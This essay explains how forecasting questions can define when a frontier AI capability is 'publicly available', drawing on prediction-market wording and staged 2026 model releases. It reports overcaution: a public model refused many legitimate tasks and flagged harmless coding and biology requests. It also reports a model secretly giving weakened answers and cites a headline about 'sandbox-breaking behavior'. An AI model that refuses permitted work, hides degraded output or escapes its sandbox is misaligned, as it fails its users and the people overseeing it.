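# How to define "publicly available" for frontier AI capabilities in forecasting questions

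## How AI forecasting questions are settled, and what "public" can mean

A forecasting question is about a future event. People assign probabilities to the possible answers, and someone later determines which answer was correct. Several websites collect these forecasts, score them and combine them into a single estimate. Many of their questions about artificial intelligence depend on when a capability will be "publicly available", a phrase that can cover situations that occur years apart. It could arguably describe a model that a dozen partner firms may try, a chat service with a monthly fee, or a file that anyone can download and run at home.

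Resolution criteria and a resolver turn a vague question into one that a website can score. The criteria are the written rules for deciding the outcome, and the resolver is the person, platform or voting body that applies them. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares the criteria to a legal contract that forecasters accept by taking part. If two careful readers interpret the criteria differently, one of them will score poorly through no fault of their own. The combined forecast also suffers because it averages answers to two different questions.

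### Who decides

On Metaculus, people submit probabilities rather than bets, and only the site's administrators can resolve a question. They may choose Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or Annulled if events overturned an assumption behind the question, and in both cases nobody is scored. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* forbid question authors from reserving the decision for themselves. A Metaculus checklist for moderators adds that, unless the author stresses otherwise, a question resolves according to the true answer, even if the source it names reports something else. If a developer said its model was open to everyone but most people could not use it, the statement alone would presumably not be enough to settle the question.

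On Manifold, by contrast, users bet with play money, and whoever creates a market resolves it. Creators can use their own judgment and even settle a market at a percentage between Yes and No. Moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional cases. James, one of the founders, presented this approach at the start as a deliberate break from sites that insist on objective criteria.

People bet real money on the other two. On Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, and if a dispute persists, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, decides outcomes itself under each contract's rules.

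Different people can therefore judge the same wording. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies a Metaculus question and is meant to follow the same criteria. The two should agree in a clear case, but in a borderline one, the market's creator on Manifold and the team of administrators on Metaculus could read the same sentence differently without breaking their own site's rules.

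### The clairvoyance test

A standard check for a question's wording is the clarity test, which Ronald Howard described in *Decision Analysis* (1988). A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, but has no judgment, could settle it without asking what its author meant. Metaculus' guidelines credit a version of the test to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. One of their examples of a question that struggles with it is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. The clairvoyant could know everything the system ever did and still not know what counts as a goal.

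"Publicly available" fails in the same way. The clairvoyant can see when the first partner firm logs in, how long the waiting list is, what the service costs and where it is blocked, but not which of these facts the question's author cared about.

Undefined terms made forecasts hard to settle before chatbots. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. The bet specified both a price and a deadline, which many AI questions don't. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the bet needed an arbiter.

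A question can pass the test and still resolve badly. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* describes spurious resolutions, in which an event fits the question's text but misses its point. Its example is a question about whether a government will nationalise an AI laboratory. The question resolves Yes because the United States nationalises Ford for reasons to do with car manufacturing, and Ford has a self-driving research division. A clairvoyant could easily settle this question, but nobody would learn much about AI policy from the answer.

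### Existing, announced, released, usable

When people say a technology has arrived, they can mean any of several events. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of a robotaxi company that "expands" to London, which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, all months apart. For an AI capability, there are four events to keep separate: a system has the capability, perhaps only inside a laboratory; the developer announces it; the developer releases something to somebody; and ordinary people can use the capability. The last may happen later than the release or not at all, since the first users may be a few chosen organisations and the public version may refuse the requests that made the capability newsworthy.

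The public can use a model before its official release. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, used the "GPT2" chatbots before OpenAI released GPT-4o. Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model*, a market on GPT-5, explicitly rules out test releases like these. It also excludes anything like the early preview of GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud service.

An existence question asks only whether a system with some capability exists, whoever can use it. The best-known example is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), whose full title continues "tested, and publicly announced". The criteria survive in an early wording under an older title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system must

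- pass a Turing test, in which it converses well enough to pass for a person, at the level of a named prize
- score at least 90% on a set of language puzzles
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

Either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers is enough to resolve the question. The resolution date is that of the first public description in a talk, press release or paper. "Publicly" therefore refers to the announcement rather than the system, so a company could meet every criterion with a system that no outsider ever uses.

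An access question asks whether a defined group of people can use the capability. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* was an access question about a GPT-5 release in 2023. It would resolve Yes only if anyone could use the model, either free or through a paid subscription. Polymarket's wording, which Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 8?* reproduces, also ruled out a closed test or private access, but it accepted an open waiting list. If anyone could join a waiting list for GPT-5 but few could use it yet, the release would have met Polymarket's terms and arguably failed RAND's.

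The distinction between announcement and public availability ended up not mattering for GPT-5. Metaculus had a question on each. *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) drew about 1,200 forecasters, and *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024) drew 113. Both resolved to the same hour on 7 August 2025. *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* (Goldman, 2025) covered the launch that afternoon, and the title of OpenAI's own launch page, as listed in *‘GPT-5’ directory* on gwern.net, ended with the words "Available to Everyone". Forecasters seem to have expected the announcement and release to come close together. Their final estimates were 12 August for availability and 14 August for the announcement. That order is backwards if a company announces a product before releasing it, but a two-day difference between groups of such different sizes means little.

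That was one launch, by a company that chose to announce and open on the same day. For other cases forecasters do see a gap. Beside lbiii's question, in the autumn of 2025, Metaculus listed a pair about models trained with far more computation than GPT-4: when someone would release one, and when the general public could download one. For models with 10,000 times the computation the central estimates were May 2029 and December 2031, a difference of about two and a half years. (For a million times, the download date came two months *before* the release date, which is impossible if a download counts as a release. Only 21 and 11 people had forecast.)

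### How access widens

A new capability usually reaches the laboratory's own staff first, then chosen partners, paying customers, and people with free accounts. Later come downloadable weights, the trained parameters that let others run a model themselves, and finally versions small enough for a home computer. These later steps seldom involve the original model. A company that sells access to its best system may never publish the weights, and the capability then reaches home computers because another developer's model has caught up. Any question about those steps therefore needs a way to tell when two models are equally capable.

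In July 2026, the blogger solresol gave rough estimates of the lags in a similar sequence. It starts with specialist systems, in which an existing model gets a scaffold, meaning software that supplies it with tools, instructions and checks. Forecasting is one example. According to solresol, specialist systems were already about as good as the best human forecasters by then, although none seemed to be open to public sign-up. The table below gives the lags from that point.

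| Where the capability is | Lag behind the leading general models, per solresol | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist system with a scaffold | 9 months ahead | July 2026 |
| Leading general model, for paying users | none | April 2027 |
| Best open-weight model | 4–8 months | August–December 2027 |
| Cheap or free model | 6–9 months | October 2027–January 2028 |
| Gaming PC | 14–28 months | June 2028–August 2029 |
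| Ordinary office PC | 26–40 months | June 2029–August 2030 |

The rows span up to 49 months for one capability, and each is a defensible reading of "available". The individual figures are less reliable than the spread. The nine-month figure has some support. In a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, the best systems with scaffolds beat the same models without them by 5 to 11 points, while plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. solresol admits that the lag for cheap models is based on little more than a feeling that it is about right, and also admits to a poor personal record at forecasting.

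Models also don't all go through every stage. In solresol's sequence, open weights arrive slightly before free accounts, the reverse of the usual order for a single company's product. A developer that publishes weights on the first day skips the stage at which only paying customers have access. A model can also become less available. For example, solresol mentions that Anthropic's model Fable 5 was "available again", so at some point it had been unavailable. In 2026 several leading models stopped, at least for a while, at the stage where only chosen partners have access.

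### Letting the purpose choose

Because many dates are defensible, a question writer has to decide what the answer will be used for. Suppose a company sells a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The model costs $200 a month, refuses to help with attacks and runs only in the company's own data centres. Whether its capability counts as publicly available depends on how the answer will be used.

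Someone tracking misuse wants to know what a malicious person can obtain. Refusals then matter a great deal, because a capability that the public version reliably refuses to provide is not available for this purpose. Price and legality hardly matter, since neither a $200 fee nor a law against using the model would deter a criminal gang. Publishing the weights would immediately change this assessment, and solresol argues that no government could realistically keep such a capability under control afterwards.

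Someone tracking economic use would answer differently. They would care whether the model is legal where the firm operates and cheaper than the work it replaces, and access through an employer may be enough. An honest firm loses little if the model refuses to attack other people's computers. Even a free and legal tool may change nothing for a while because, as solresol also notes, people can have access to AI and not use it.

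A third reason to ask is to test proposals for governing AI by controlling the large computing facilities that run it. These proposals can work only as long as dangerous capabilities need such facilities. The $200 service is irrelevant here, however many subscribers it has, because every request still passes through a facility that a regulator can inspect. Downloadable weights are weaker evidence than they seem if the model needs a rack of processors that cost $20,000 or more each. The event that matters is the capability running on a machine that people already have at home, which is when solresol thinks policing becomes impossible.

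So the same release can be a Yes, a No and beside the point, depending on who is asking. To get the answer they need, authors have to fix several clauses:

- **Who must be let in**, and whether a waiting list or an identity check is acceptable.
- **What the public version can do** once its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse some requests, are in place.
- **The price ceiling**, the most that a user may have to pay.
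- **What computer** the user may need.
- **Where** use must be legal.
- **The reference user**, the person with stated skills and time for whom the capability has to work.

They also need rules of evidence: whose word counts, which date applies, and whether anyone may add a clarification after forecasting has begun.

The GPT-5 questions specified far less. RAND's covered who must have access and allowed a subscription at any price. Manifold's required a "reasonable cost", with ChatGPT's Plus membership as the example, and allowed the criteria to be updated to suit the spirit of the question. Both could omit requirements for what the model had to be able to do, because they were about a product that OpenAI would name. A question about a capability can't rely on a product name, so its author has to include those requirements.

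## Who must be let in: previews, waitlists and vetted access

Anyone who lists a market on an expected AI model has to decide who counts as the public. A model is clearly available if anyone can open it in a browser, and clearly unavailable if only the company's staff can use it. Market wordings differ on the cases in between, such as when people are on a waiting list or the model hasn't reached every subscriber's account.

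### What counts as a release

Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* (2026) has much the same access terms as the site's GPT-5 market. An open beta or "open rolling waitlist signups" would count, but a closed beta or private access would not. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* is a much shorter template in which the exchange fills in the company, model and date. Its only detail about access is that a closed beta doesn't count, while release to "only some paid members" does. Manifold required a broad official release of GPT-5, either free or at a reasonable cost.

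Three invented cases are enough to make each pair of sites disagree.

| Case | Polymarket | Kalshi | Manifold (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can join a waiting list, but the company has admitted only a few thousand people | Yes | Probably No | No |
| The company gives the model to the thousand subscribers who have paid for longest | No | Yes | No |
| Anyone can buy access, but only with a plan that costs $2,000 a month | Yes | Yes | No |

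Under Polymarket's text, the first case resolves Yes unless the resolver gives weight to the word "rolling". A rolling waitlist keeps admitting people, so one that had stopped might not qualify. But the text sets no minimum rate, so a list that admits ten people a day is still rolling. Kalshi's template doesn't mention waitlists. With only a few thousand users, the release resembles a closed beta, but closed betas usually require an invitation, and anyone could join this list.

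The second case shows how little Kalshi's wording requires. "Some paid members" could mean a thousand people, with no way for anyone else to buy access.

Wording also varies between markets on the same site. Manifold's GPT-5 market ruled out early access through Microsoft's cloud service. In Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* (2026), either a listing in a major cloud catalogue or developer access through the API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model, was enough. One trader, apparently a bot, bought Yes at 96% because API access "alone satisfies the criterion", even if Anthropic aimed the model at institutions.

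Polymarket had two contracts with almost the same title about models that Anthropic suspended in June 2026. Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) required public access within the United States. The other contract, about Mythos 5, required access for only one US partner or client who had lost it. Orrery's *Will Claude Mythos 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* (2026), a page on a site that archives Polymarket's markets, shows that the second contract had settled Yes by 1 July. A trader who read only the titles would have expected "US customers" to mean the same thing in both, though one partner is a reasonable threshold for a question about partners.

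### How the 2026 releases opened

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its first outside users on 7 April 2026, all partners in Project Glasswing, a security programme for organisations that Anthropic had approved. According to Root.cz's *Anhropic poslal svoji AI k psychiatrovi*, Anthropic would release the model to large companies such as Apple and Microsoft but not to the public, for fear that people would exploit the software flaws it could find.

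Ordinary users got access to a Mythos-family model 63 days later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released the more limited Claude Fable 5. Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026) records that Polymarket's contract for that date settled Yes. By then, Polymarket had added a sentence to its rules so that any "Mythos-class" model would count. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos* reports that this change infuriated people who had bet on other dates. The exclusion of private access seems to have worked as intended, since two months of use by Glasswing partners had not caused the market to resolve.

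**GPT-5.6 Sol.** OpenAI's preview was shorter. When the company announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, most users had to wait (Mirchandani, 2026, *OpenAI reveals its most advanced GPT-5.6 model*). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, described the first users as a "small group of trusted partners". GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's top model, opened to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

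Traders appear to have treated the preview as private access, since they kept betting on a release date. Orrery's *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 2, 2026?* shows that contract still trading at 3 cents, which implies a probability of about 3%. Polymarket's *When will GPT-5.6 be released?* uses the date on which the general public gets access, so the answer should be 9 July. Smaller and cheaper versions also counted, so an early public release of Luna, the light model of the family, could have settled the question before anyone outside the preview had used Sol. Luna actually came later. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available* says free users got it about a month after Sol's launch and never got Sol.

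**GPT-6 Astra** is harder to date because OpenAI opened access in stages. OpenAI introduced it on 3 September, but at first only enterprise customers on its cybersecurity platform could use it, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Paying users complained, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI began to let in Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans a day after the launch. Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra artık ChatGPT Plus’a geliyor*, dates access for $20 Plus subscribers to 5 September.

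"Opening" here meant that OpenAI had started adding accounts. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* warned on 13 September that people on an eligible plan might not have the model yet, and that OpenAI hadn't said when they would get it. Free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan had no access. Plus subscribers could use Astra in the Work and Codex tools but not in ordinary chat.

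So Astra became available on 3, 4 or 5 September, or on some later day when the last eligible account received it. A contract with a distant deadline avoids most of this difficulty. In mid-August, traders on Polymarket gave GPT-6 a 43% chance of release by 30 September and an 84% chance by the end of the year, according to Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*. The three September dates all meet both deadlines. In a market with a separate answer for each day, like the one on GPT-5.6, there would have been a dispute over which date counted.

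**Gemini 4 Argon.** Google announced Argon on 30 September, starting with selected cybersecurity partners. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* explains that they got access through Fairwind, a programme in which Google vets organisations and then admits approved teams. On 13 October Google opened the model more widely. Kavukcuoglu's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has the page title "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026), published the same day, is narrower and names subscribers to the AI Pro and Ultra plans. According to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*, developers also needed a paid account, and free users still had no access.

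"Everyone" therefore meant everyone who pays. Paid access counts as a Yes under both Polymarket's and Kalshi's wording, so the imprecise title would not have caused an error there. But a resolver who relied on the title for a question about free access would have got the answer wrong.

Most of the November releases had no preview stage. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it worked on stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went to the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans on its launch day, 17 November, but again not to free accounts, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI har nettopp lansert GPT-6.2* (2026). Google released three more Gemini 4 models that month. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a free tier for one of them, Hydrogen.

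On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which TecAdmin describes as the same underlying model. Anyone could buy Fable 5.2, but only verified organisations could get access to Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards.

| Model | First outside access | Open to ordinary buyers | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 7 April | 9 June (Fable 5) | 63 |
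| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 9 July | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 4 September ($100 plan), 5 September ($20 plan), both gradual | 1–2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 9 November | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Not open | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 17 November | 0 |

Seven releases by three companies are too few to establish a trend. The rows show two kinds of restriction. OpenAI and Google delayed public access, usually by less than two weeks. Anthropic withheld one version from the public entirely, so a question about when "Mythos" becomes available could stay open indefinitely unless the question's author says whether Fable counts.

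### Selection and waiting

One possible test is that nobody selects the users. It gives the right answer for Glasswing, the GPT-5.6 preview, Astra's first day and Fairwind, and news reports usually make it clear when a company has picked its first customers. "Nobody" is better than "the developer does not" because, if officials draw up the list of users, a test that mentions only the developer would count a very exclusive release as public. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate*, raised the matter of government involvement in the GPT-5.6 preview. Polymarket closed a similar gap in *US government rescinds Claude Fable 5 foreigner ban by…?* (2026), under which permission for "select companies" would not qualify.

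The test is whether everyone who meets the published conditions gets in, even if some get in before others. Every gradual rollout involves some selection, and OpenAI or its software determined which Plus accounts got Astra first. But any Plus subscriber could expect to get it eventually, whereas a firm outside Glasswing might never have got access. How soon people get in needs a separate test.

If a question sets a maximum wait, a resolver can check whether an open waiting list counts as public access. Suppose 600,000 people are on the list and the company admits 10,000 a day. Someone who joins now waits 60 days, so under a 30-day limit the model isn't public yet. If 10,000 more people join every day, the list stays the same length and the wait stays at 60 days. The company would have to admit 20,000 a day to cut the wait to 30 days. Under Polymarket's text, the question would resolve Yes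 in all of these cases from the first day.

Any allowance for waiting time has to be counted from the day a person applies. If a 30-day allowance were counted from launch, two partner-only previews would qualify as public releases, GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and Argon on 30 September, because ordinary buyers could use each of them 13 days after the first partners did.

A long limit also delays the answer. If someone signs up on the last day before a deadline and the limit is 30 days, the resolver may have to wait a month to learn whether the model was available in time. The author can avoid this by requiring that applicants have access by the deadline. The limit should also be short compared with the differences that forecasters care about. A month hardly matters if they are predicting the year, but even three days is long if they are predicting the exact day, as in the GPT-5.6 market.

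### Counting users

A minimum number of users would not reliably show whether a model is open to the public. With a threshold of 100,000, a model restricted to forty partner firms with 2,500 engineers each would qualify, while a specialised model that anyone could buy might fail because it attracted only 5,000 people. The resolver would also usually depend on the company for the figure. A count also makes no distinction between light and heavy access. Engadget gives the estimated limit for Astra as 5 to 45 messages every five hours on the Plus plan and 100 to 900 on the $200 plan, but a subscriber to either plan would count as one user.

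Counting users can catch releases that are only nominally public, such as when a company opens sign-ups but admits almost nobody. Setting a maximum wait for access also catches these cases, without penalising a model for being unpopular.

A test based on the share of users with access also requires someone to choose which users to count. If 5% of a chat service's users pay, a model open to all subscribers but no free users reaches at most 5% of users. It fails a 10% test even though anyone could subscribe immediately. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never reached free users, could have failed such a test permanently. The test measures how many people are willing to pay, and a price ceiling deals with that more directly.

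A percentage threshold is more useful for rollouts. The question could require that 90% of subscribers on an eligible plan have the model. If the company doesn't publish the figure, the resolver can message 10 randomly chosen subscribers and require that at least 8 have access. The sample would pass about 93% of the time if the true share is 90%, and about 5% of the time if it is only 50%. Choosing subscribers at random is the hard part, because people who are still waiting for a model are probably more likely to post about it than people who have it.

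### Identity checks and business-only sale

If nearly every adult in the covered places can pass a model's identity check, the check mainly affects what the company knows about its users rather than who can use the model. Banks ask for a passport to open a current account, for example, and nobody would call the account a restricted product. This is the argument for treating such a model as public, and it seems sufficient for questions about economic use.

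For questions about misuse, there is a stronger case that a model requiring proof of identity is not public. A company can permanently ban a person it has identified, whereas someone using a throwaway email address can return after a ban. Criminals may also hesitate to attach their real names to requests. However, people borrow and steal identities, so a check that stops casual misuse may not stop a determined group. The best solution is probably to count the model as public and ask a second question about access without proof of identity.

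Some checks also cover the applicant's line of work. Organisations can get Mythos 5.2 through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program, and Enterprise customers can also reach it through a service called Claude Security. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that an organisation doing general software or knowledge work has no route to it, so a programmer with a valid passport and enough money would still fail the check. This is vetted access, and a definition of "publicly available" that included it would be nearly useless.

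A question can define public access by the share of adults who could pass the company's checks, perhaps with a minimum of 90%. That share should include the many people who could pass but won't bother to try. This criterion is better than drawing the line between checks on identity and checks on purpose, because a company might only ask users to tick a box saying that their purpose is lawful, which anyone can do.

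A percentage threshold is ambiguous until the question's author names the places it covers. A check for US citizenship might just meet a 90% threshold among adults living in the United States, but it would exclude more than nine in ten people worldwide. Polymarket's contract on the return of Fable 5 would have counted access as public even if Anthropic had excluded customers by nationality. Age checks are simpler because the author can define the public as adults. The check then excludes only those members of the public whom it misclassifies as children.

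Products sold only to businesses are the hardest case to classify. Much economic use happens at work, so a tool that any firm can buy may matter more than one that people use at home. But employees can't choose to have it. Engadget points out that access for Astra's Enterprise users also depended on their workspace permissions, so an employer could withhold the model even after OpenAI had released it. And if a sales team has to agree to each contract, the seller can turn anybody away, which makes access selective again. A fair compromise is to count a business product if a one-person firm can buy it at a listed price without anyone's approval. The paid API for Argon appears to meet that standard, but Mythos 5.2 does not.

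An author who accepted all of these arguments might write the clause as follows:

> Any adult in the covered places can get access by signing up and paying the listed price. Nobody selects among applicants. At least 90% of adults there could pass any required identity or age check. At least 90% of applicants who meet these conditions have access within seven days.

If new accounts worked promptly, this gives 9 June for Fable 5, 9 July for GPT-5.6 Sol, 13 October for Argon and 17 November for GPT-6.2 Astra. Mythos 5.2 still resolves No. GPT-6 Astra is still a hard case, because someone who subscribed to Plus on 5 September could still have been waiting on 13 September. But by then Engadget listed Astra as available to developers through the API. If API access counts, a resolver could have tested this by opening an account and spending a few dollars.

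## Whether the public version has the capability

Opening an account shows a resolver that the public can use a model, but not whether the model will do what the question is about. A company can sell the same underlying model that made the news, possibly under the same name, but limit it so that it refuses some requests, uses less computation on each answer, has fewer tools or stops after a few dozen messages.

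### One model, two versions

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Everyone else got Fable 5, which uses separate AI systems called classifiers to check for risky requests. If the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user is told. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model.

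Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the other sessions Fable's performance was "effectively the same" as Mythos's. But in Anthropic's tests on cyberattacks, one of the restricted subjects, Fable made no progress when the classifiers were set to block requests outright.

In June, the public got most of the model's ability to write software, but not its ability to attack software. Polymarket's contract on a "Mythos-class" release was about a model, so resolving it Yes was reasonable. But the contract would have misled anyone who used it to predict when the public would get the ability to attack software.

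The 5% figure measures how often users meet the restrictions, not how much capability they lose. Suppose 2% of sessions are about computer security and another 2% about biology. Anthropic could redirect all of them and still report a figure below 5%, although the public would have none of the model's extra ability in either subject. Evaluators, who ask more technical questions than most users, met the restrictions more often. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, recorded redirected requests in about 8% of its tasks. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), Fable refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments, and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions set by the evaluator Vals AI.

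### The same name at different times

Anthropic has repeatedly changed what Fable will answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after launch. Within days, Fable answered it normally.

Other changes lowered the public version's performance. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of a government directive, then restored it in July with an added classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. Mercor, which runs a software engineering benchmark called APEX-SWE, then measured a score of 54.8%, roughly 10 points lower than in June. If a question set the pass mark at 60%, Fable 5 would have had the capability in June and lost it in July.

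In August, Anthropic announced a change that cut biology-related redirections by about 85% in its tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable became more useful for things like interpreting lab results, but Anthropic said it still wasn't usable for professional biology research. A question about medical explanations could therefore have resolved in August, even though Anthropic released no new model that day. The November version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. It still blocks most biology research and the writing of exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

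Users couldn't see one of the original restrictions. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic, and it agreed to make the restriction visible after researchers protested. While the restriction was hidden, a resolver who checked only for refusals would have missed it.

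### Scores from versions that nobody can buy

A resolver can't always rely on a published benchmark score, because the score may come from a version without the public safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits, but OpenAI ran that test without production safeguards. OpenAI says on the same page that the public version will help people review and patch code but will refuse more advanced tasks, such as creating proof-of-concept exploits. The public version would presumably do very badly on ExploitBench.

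OpenAI's comparison table lists a score of 28.4% for Claude Fable 5 on ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, but according to a footnote, the figure comes from Mythos. A resolver who missed the footnote would credit the public model with the restricted model's result. OpenAI left Fable out of three life-science comparisons because the model refused most of the questions.

Even a test of the public version can produce two scores, depending on whether help from other models counts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 was allowed to answer what Fable refused. Counting refusals as failures reduced the score to 55.56% and moved Fable from 2nd place to 94th. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, with help from other models counted,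 and 79.03% without. Other models helped with 23 of the 267 tasks, and the gap between the scores suggests that about 16 of those 23 succeeded. A question with an 80% pass mark would resolve differently under the two counts.

If the question names Fable, the lower score is the right one. If it asks about a capability, an answer from Opus should count, since the user gets a correct answer whichever model wrote it. But the user has to receive that answer. Anthropic's apps switch to Opus automatically, while its API by default blocks the request and returns a reason, so the same prompt can succeed in the app and fail in the API.

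The same model can also perform differently in different products, even when it refuses no tasks. Snorkel AI lists Astra's pass rate on 101 spreadsheet-modelling tasks as 15.8% (16 tasks) through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and 7.9% (8 tasks) through ChatGPT. The tester should be free to use whichever public product works best, because a member of the public can do the same.

### Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores

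Test conditions can also make a model look less capable than the version people buy. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both are for the same model on the same semi-private set of games, but with different scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses.

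The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use memory features designed by its own developer. For Astra, these features kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that it could continue working. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter harness is better for finding out what a customer can get from one of them.

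OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made this argument in July about the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT and Codex already used the two settings, and any API customer could turn them on. With both on, Sol's score on 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but it is hard to see why a question about public access should ignore features the public already has.

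The public can't reproduce either of Astra's scores exactly, because ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private games. But someone with an API account and some programming skill could use ARC Prize's open-source code to run either harness on the public games. The Provider Adapter result is the better guide to what they would get from Astra. That run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098, though either is a large sum for a household.

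Effort settings also complicate the comparison. Moving from maximum to medium effort reduced Astra's score from 62.7% to 38.6% on the Standard harness, but only from 98.6% to 98.4% on the Provider Adapter. A cheap plan that capped effort at medium might therefore lose much of the capability or almost none, depending on the harness. OpenAI's launch scores are the highest reached at any effort level, and the company warns that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly from what it tested.

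Any pass mark above 62.7% and up to 99.9% gives opposite answers depending on the harness, so a question that uses this benchmark has to name the harness. News reports may mix scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

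### Public results from a private system

Customers could at least try to reproduce OpenAI's claims with Astra, but in October 2026, OpenAI published mathematics from a model it had not released. The announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, covered 722 manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians could read and use the results, but they couldn't give the model their own problems.

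Proofs like these can be excellent evidence that a capability exists, because their correctness doesn't depend on who has access to the system that wrote them. They are almost irrelevant to whether the public has access. A question that requires a mathematical capability to be "publicly demonstrated" will resolve Yes on such a release, even if the public cannot use the system.

Even after a model is released, the public may not be able to match the results its developer announced. OpenAI launched Astra with a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous limit of 240. Astra helped establish the result, and paying customers soon had access to the model. But a subscriber can't learn from the proof alone how many attempts it took or how much the mathematicians contributed. One success is weak evidence that an ordinary user could get similar results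 on demand.

### Testing through an ordinary account

The remedy is to define the capability by a task and a pass mark. Someone then runs the task through an account that any member of the public could open, under the default terms. A clause for a question about economic use might read:

> A tester completes at least 80 of 100 tasks of the stated kind within the stated time, using an ordinary account under default terms with the normal safeguards on. The tester may use any product and setting open to all buyers but may not try to get around safeguards. An answer counts no matter which model produces it. Refusals, blocked requests and tasks left unfinished because of usage limits count as failures.

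Fable 5 could have passed in June if the test used coding tasks of suitable difficulty. On exploit-writing tasks, Fable 5 and the launch version of Astra should both fail, regardless of how Mythos scores. The model behind OpenAI's October mathematics results fails because the tester has no account that gives access to it. The clause also covers hidden restrictions, because a deliberately weakened answer fails if it is wrong.

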